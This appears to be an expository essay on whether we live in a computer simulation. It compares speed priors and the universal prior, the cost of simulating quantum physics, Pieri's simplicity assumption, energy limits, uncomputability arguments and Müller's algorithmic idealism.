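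Schmidhuber is more optimistic about simulations inside simulations. An observer could build a machine that runs every possible universe on Schmidhuber's fastest schedule. If the nth moment of the observer's own universe takes computing at most proportional to n, the inner runs are slower than the outer ones only by a constant factor. Schmidhuber proves that programs whose slowdown grows without limit lose all their probability as observations accumulate, while a constant slowdown leaves a fixed disadvantage. A slowdown by a factor of 10³⁰ would still be a disadvantage of about 100 bits.

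### Quantum physics and the choice of machine

Our physics seems to be very slow to run on a classical computer, meaning one that doesn't exploit quantum effects. Aaronson estimates that simulating the observable universe would take about 2 to the power of 10¹²² steps, since each of its 10¹²² qubits can double the work. If running time counts, it affects the odds that we are simulated by the inhabitants of a Game of Life grid only through the ratio of the simulation's running time to that of the direct description. The grid is classical, so the simulation would be very slow, but the direct description would be very slow too if the reference machine is also classical. The slowness of our physics would be a strong objection to the simulation if the reference machine could run quantum physics quickly.

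| Reference machine | Host universe | Extra cost of the simulation route |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Classical | Overhead and unused matter only |
| Classical | Quantum, with twice as many entangled qubits as ours | About 10¹²² bits |
| Quantum | Quantum | Overhead and unused matter only |
| Quantum | Classical | About 10¹²² bits |

In the second case the machine has to follow the whole quantum state of the host, and doubling the number of qubits squares the number of steps. A program could avoid this if the simulating computer had little entanglement with its surroundings, because the program could then handle the computer and the surroundings separately. All four rows also depend on the assumption that no fast classical method exists for simulating quantum systems, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

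The choice of reference machine is therefore a worse problem for a speed prior than for the universal prior. Changing machines alters description lengths by at most a fixed amount, but it can change running times by a factor that grows with the length of the computation. If one machine takes the square of the number of steps that another takes, a universe that needs 10¹⁵⁰ steps on the faster machine gets a penalty about 500 bits larger on the slower one. The difference in running time between a quantum machine and a classical one could be exponential.

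### Reasons to penalise running time

Schmidhuber bases his case for the penalty on what a programmer with limited resources would do. He argues that anyone running all the universes would sensibly choose the fastest method, that nobody can complete a computation that needs infinite resources, and that people are less likely to start a computation the more resources it needs. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* and *The New AI* both turn this into a postulate that the total prior probability of everything that takes longer than time t to compute is at most inversely proportional to t.

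That is an awkward basis for comparing simulation with base reality. If somebody runs our universe on a computer, they have a reason to prefer a universe that takes less computation. In base reality nobody runs anything, and a program is only a way of measuring how simple the laws are, so a long running time uses up nobody's resources. Someone who believes that universes exist because some process computes them can reasonably penalise time, but this belief is already close to assuming that we are simulated.

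Counting running time also has a practical advantage, because no algorithm can compute the universal prior. Filan and colleagues show that a computer can approximate Schmidhuber's speed prior in exponential time and their own variant in doubly exponential time. Neither can be done in polynomial time, the usual standard for a feasible computation. They also show that their variant predicts nearly as well as Solomonoff's prior when the data come from a source whose probabilities are quick to estimate. If a fast program fully determines the data, the number of errors made by either speed prior grows only with the logarithm of the number of predictions. Nobody knows how well Schmidhuber's version performs on random data.

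These results support using a speed prior for prediction, but they don't favour it over the universal prior, which predicts slightly better and doesn't require a fast source. They also don't settle whether we live in base reality or a simulation, because two programs that agree on every observation predict equally well.

Schmidhuber draws two predictions about physics from the speed prior. The first is that apparent randomness comes from a short, fast program, so the decay times of widely separated neutrons should follow some common pattern. He acknowledged that there was no evidence for this, and suggested that nobody had looked systematically. The second is that the probability of our universe lasting 2ⁿ times as long as it has so far is at most 2⁻ⁿ, unless its early history was unusually hard to compute. By this reasoning, the chance that it lasts 14 trillion years is at most about one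 in a thousand.

On a classical reference machine, the speed prior would also lead us to expect large quantum computers to fail. The best general methods for simulating a quantum computer classically take about twice as many steps for each extra qubit. A universe in which quantum theory fails beyond a modest number of qubits would take far fewer steps to compute, which would make it far more probable under this prior. Each additional qubit that physicists get to work as quantum theory predicts is therefore up to one bit of evidence against the prior.

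### Whether our universe looks cheap to run

Someone who keeps the universal prior can still use running time as evidence about whether we are simulated. The weight of the direct description doesn't depend on how long our laws take to run, but simulators have to supply the computing power. Laws that need unusually little computation would therefore suggest that we are simulated, and laws that need a lot would suggest that we aren't. Under a speed prior this evidence is weaker, because we should expect base reality to have laws that need little computation too.

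Observing a feature of our universe can multiply the odds that we are simulated by at most one divided by the feature's probability in base reality. If half of all inhabited, unsimulated universes have some feature that saves computation, finding it here at most doubles the odds. Adjusting the odds for computing requirements counts them twice if the estimate of the selection probability q already accounts for them. If simulators give equal hardware to laws that need little computation and laws that need a lot, we are more likely to find ourselves under the laws that need little only if programs locate people by number and not by matter.

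Locality is the clearest way our physics reduces the computation needed to simulate it. What happens in each place depends directly only on its immediate surroundings, and no signal travels faster than light. Schmidhuber suggests that simple processors, each connected to a few neighbours, might therefore be able to compute our universe. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe acted directly on every other one, a straightforward simulation would need about 10¹⁶⁰ calculations per step instead of 10⁸⁰. But locality is probably common even in universes that nobody simulates. The Game of Life is local, as are the other simple grids in which people have looked for replicators, so locality may provide only a bit or two of evidence for simulation.

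Quantum mechanics is evidence in the other direction, at least for some hosts. Writing down a general state of 300 qubits takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A civilisation with classical computers would have a strong reason to invent laws that gave it interesting chemistry without so much computation. Quantum mechanics therefore counts against the Game of Life, which is classical, as our host.

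Running time counts much less against simulators with quantum computers. Aaronson cites work by Jordan, Lee and Preskill, who showed that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate two simplified theories of interacting particles. Our particle physics is harder to simulate because it distinguishes left from right. When physicists put such a theory on a grid of points, they get an unwanted extra symmetry. In 2024 Aaronson reported progress on this problem, including a method that simulates a theory with an additional dimension and finds the desired theory on its boundary. Simulating our physics on a quantum computer looks possible, but it would take a lot of computation.

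The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder is less sure that a computer could simulate our physics. She argued that a grid of bits won't reproduce continuous symmetries, such as the one that gives all steadily moving observers the same laws. Aaronson replied that quantum gravity seems to allow only a finite number of qubits in any bounded region, perhaps 10⁶⁹ per square metre of its surface, with smooth space emerging as an approximation. Hossenfelder answered that nobody has shown how to do such a simulation, though she doesn't claim it is impossible, and that people who say we live in one should solve that problem first.

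The size of our universe also seems to waste computation. Hutter puts the number of stars at about 3 × 10²², and we know of life around only one. The universal prior doesn't penalize the computation those stars require, but a simulator interested in people would have to compute a huge number of irrelevant ones. A simulator studying galaxies would have a use for them, and one who faked the sky would avoid most of the computation.

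If parts of our world are faked, we also can't infer from its appearance how much computation it takes. In a comment on Aaronson's 2024 post, Hossenfelder asked how a program could give consistent answers to everything we might check without simulating the whole universe, and said climate scientists could use such a method. Another commenter pointed out that video games draw a convincing night sky as a flat picture. But players don't measure the spectra of a game's stars or compare results from different telescopes, and a fake that survived such tests might take much more computation than a picture.

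### Pieri's prediction that we will stay at home

In *The Simplicity Assumption and Some Implications of the Simulation Argument*, Pieri (2021) supposes that we are simulated, and that among all the simulations anyone has run of a civilisation like ours, those that take less computing are more common. Pieri derives predictions from this. The "simplicity assumption" concerns how much computing a simulation takes, not the length of its laws.

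There are some plausible reasons for the assumption. More simulators can run simulations that need little computation, scientists would repeat whichever adequate simulation needs the least computation many times to get reliable statistics, and a simulation inside another simulation has to be small. Pieri draws an analogy with Asteroids, an old arcade game that runs on very weak devices and even appears, as a clone, inside a later video game.

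Two models quantify the assumption. In the weak version, simulators devote the same total computing power to each size of simulation, so a simulation that needs a thousandth of the power is a thousand times as common. In the strong version, every way of dividing the available power into simulations is equally frequent. There are vastly more ways to divide it into many small simulations than into a few large ones, so here the smaller simulation is about 10³² times as common. Pieri considers both models unrealistic and expects the truth to lie between them.

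The computation a simulation needs is at least proportional to the number of atoms it models in detail, multiplied by how long it runs. Extending the detailed region from our Solar System to the nearest 25 light years adds hundreds of stars and requires at least 100 times as much computation. Pieri concludes that a simulation in which we travel that far is 100 times less likely than one that confines us to the Solar System in the weak version of the argument, and a billion times less likely in the strong version. A simulation that covers the whole Milky Way is about a trillion times less likely even in the weak version. Pieri also gives us at most a 1 percent chance of ever contacting aliens, and expects simulators to shut us down after some milestone, once they have seen what they wanted.

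These predictions assume that simulators have limited computing power and that the computation needed rises roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, but they don't require the host to share our physics. Pieri notes that they would fail if some method made the computation rise only with the logarithm of the number of atoms.

A more serious difficulty is that simulating our experiences would take the least computation if the simulation contained a single mind and fed it sensations. Pieri concedes that the assumption makes us overwhelmingly likely to be such minds, unless we rule them out separately, and replies that the predictions would then apply to the world such a mind perceives. But the assumption's predictions about space travel are hard to trust if it also implies that you are probably the only person in the world.

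On Pieri's argument, spreading through our galaxy would be strong evidence against the simulation hypothesis, but never doing so would be only weak evidence for it. Suppose one unsimulated civilisation in ten spreads through its galaxy, and one simulated civilisation in a trillion does. If we spread through ours, the odds that we are simulated fall by a factor of 100 billion. If we never do, they rise by only about 11 percent, because most unsimulated civilisations never do either. Pieri recognises the first point, saying that expansion to galactic distances would make the hypothesis extremely unlikely.

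Pieri also speculates that current disagreements over how fast the universe is expanding could be a sign that the sky is only roughly simulated. A commenter under Aaronson's 2024 post argued that we might never find such a sign, because simulators could run a routine to detect when people had discovered a fault, then rewind the simulation and repair it.

### The energy bill

In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza estimated how much energy it would take to simulate our world. He considered simulations of the whole visible universe, of Earth alone, and of Earth at a low resolution that still fits observations of high-energy neutrinos. He concluded that no universe with the same physics as ours could run any of these simulations, whatever its technology.

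A rough calculation shows why the figures are so large. Erasing one bit at the present temperature of empty space takes at least 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. Erasing 10¹²² bits, one for each qubit of the observable universe, would therefore take at least 2.6 × 10⁹⁹ joules, about 3 × 10²⁹ times the energy in all its ordinary matter. A standard upper limit on the information in a body with Earth's mass and radius is about 10⁷⁵ bits. Erasing that many would take at least the energy released by converting about 140,000 Suns entirely into radiation.

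Simulators with our physics might need far less. The minimum energy applies to erasing information, not storing it, so a reversible computer could avoid most of that energy use. The minimum also falls with temperature, so a civilisation could use less energy by waiting for the universe to cool. Aaronson describes 10¹²² qubits as an upper limit that may be extremely loose. Bostrom's simulators, who compute only what people notice, would generate a neutrino detector's readings without modelling the rock beneath it.

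Vazza accepts that universes with very different physics could simulate ours. His estimates therefore apply mainly to the kind of simulators Bostrom describes and hardly affect the simplicity argument.

### Whether a computer can run our physics at all

Also in 2025, the physicist Mir Faizal and colleagues claimed that our universe can't be a simulation because physics isn't fully algorithmic. They rely on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that if a computer could list a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from those axioms. They argue that a computable theory of quantum gravity would have similar gaps, so physical reality must include something no algorithm can capture.

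Inferring uncomputable events from unprovable statements looks like a mistake. No algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern in the Game of Life, whether the pattern will eventually die out, but the next step is easy to work out by hand. A simulator only has to compute each next step, and doesn't have to prove every truth about where the steps will lead.

Roger Penrose suggests more specifically that uncomputable physics might come from quantum gravity and, according to Aaronson, cites a 1980s paper by Geroch and Hartle. Some approaches to quantum gravity add up contributions from all possible four-dimensional shapes, and no algorithm can tell in every case whether two such shapes are equivalent. A commenter replied that this shows only that one method of calculation involves an undecidable problem, and that another method might give the same answers without it. Aaronson thinks quantum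 gravity is more likely to explain why nature is computable, because many hypothetical machines that could outdo any ordinary computer would have to pack so much energy into so little space that they would collapse into black holes.

If Faizal and colleagues were right, a host with uncomputable physics could still simulate us, as Aaronson pointed out the year before their paper. The simplicity argument would have a bigger problem, because K0 would be undefined. We could still compare programs that reproduce our observations so far, since for any finite string, some program prints it. But both the direct description and the simulation would then describe only an approximation to our physics.

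### Müller's observers without a universe

Müller (2026), in *Algorithmic Idealism*, asks what an observer should expect to experience next, rather than which universe contains us. He calls all the information that makes up an observer at one moment a "self state". He proposes a law of nature under which the chance of each possible next self state depends only on the present one, and equals the probability that an ideal method of induction would give it. In the version he has worked out, that method is based on Solomonoff's prior, with no penalty for running time.

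The theory then predicts an external world instead of assuming one. For that version, Müller proves that an observer's experiences settle into the pattern of any given computable world with probability at least 2⁻ᴷ. Here K is the length of the shortest program for that world together with the observer's place in it, much as in UDASSA. Observers should therefore often find themselves in what looks like a universe with short laws. The theory agrees with ordinary physics only if an algorithm can compute the probabilities of an experiment's results from a description of the experiment. Müller considers this a much weaker assumption than a universe made of discrete, deterministic steps.

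On Müller's view, Bostrom's counting is irrelevant because the number of copies of a self state has no effect on what happens next. He therefore denies that you are probably simulated, even if simulated people vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. He also denies that you are probably unsimulated. If a simulation runs without interference, the same self state occurs both in it and in an unsimulated universe with the same laws, and there is no further fact about which one you are in. Whether you are simulated is a meaningful question only if information gets in from outside, for instance if the Moon vanished and a creature appeared in its place to announce that it had made us.

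Müller concludes that switching off a simulation does not end its inhabitants' experience. He imagines someone running a simple simulated world on a desktop computer and watching an inhabitant called Charlie. If the owner shuts the computer down, Charlie disappears from the screen, but the best prediction from her self state is still that her world will continue, so that is what she experiences. If the owner instead puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house, the figure on the screen sees the rabbit, while Charlie herself most likely goes on without it. If Müller is right, Pieri's simulators could turn us off after every milestone without our ever noticing.

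Applied to the simplicity argument, Müller's approach adds the weights of a direct description and a host's program if both produce our observations and agree about what comes next. The odds between them affect our predictions only when simulators interfere. Suppose hosts supply 99.9 percent of the weight, and simulators visibly interfere tomorrow in 1 percent of that weight. The chance that we see interference tomorrow is then about 1 percent.

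Müller expects such chances to be very small, because induction extends the regularities we have already observed. He says shutting down Charlie's world would change her prospects only by an unimaginably tiny amount, since the explanation in which an outer world simulates hers contributes so little. That is reasonable when a complicated universe like ours simulates a simple one. But when the outer universe is the simpler of the two, that explanation could contribute the larger part, and Christiano argues that inhabitants of such universes would have reasons to interfere. Müller says his claim about strange experiences still needs a proof in a precise version of the theory. The only version so far can't represent an observer who forgets anything, and he is working on a replacement.
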